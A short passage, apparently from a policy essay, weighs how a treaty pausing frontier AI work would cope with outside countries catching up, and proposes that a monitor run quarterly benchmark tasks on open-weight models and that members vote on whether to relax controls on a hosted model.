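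Finally, a country outside the treaty may already have the capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Reversion still keeps a similar tool away from ordinary criminals if the outsider is an intelligence agency that keeps its model secret. But if the outsider has published the weights, criminals can download them, and reversion mostly punishes the developer that agreed to the tests.

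The monitor could run the same 100 tasks on the best freely available model every quarter. If that model did as well as the one at Level 1, the members could vote to return the hosted model to Level 2 and focus on patching. But this would give anyone who wanted the controls lifted a reason to help an outsider publish a strong model, so requiring a vote each time would be better than writing an automatic exemption into the clause.
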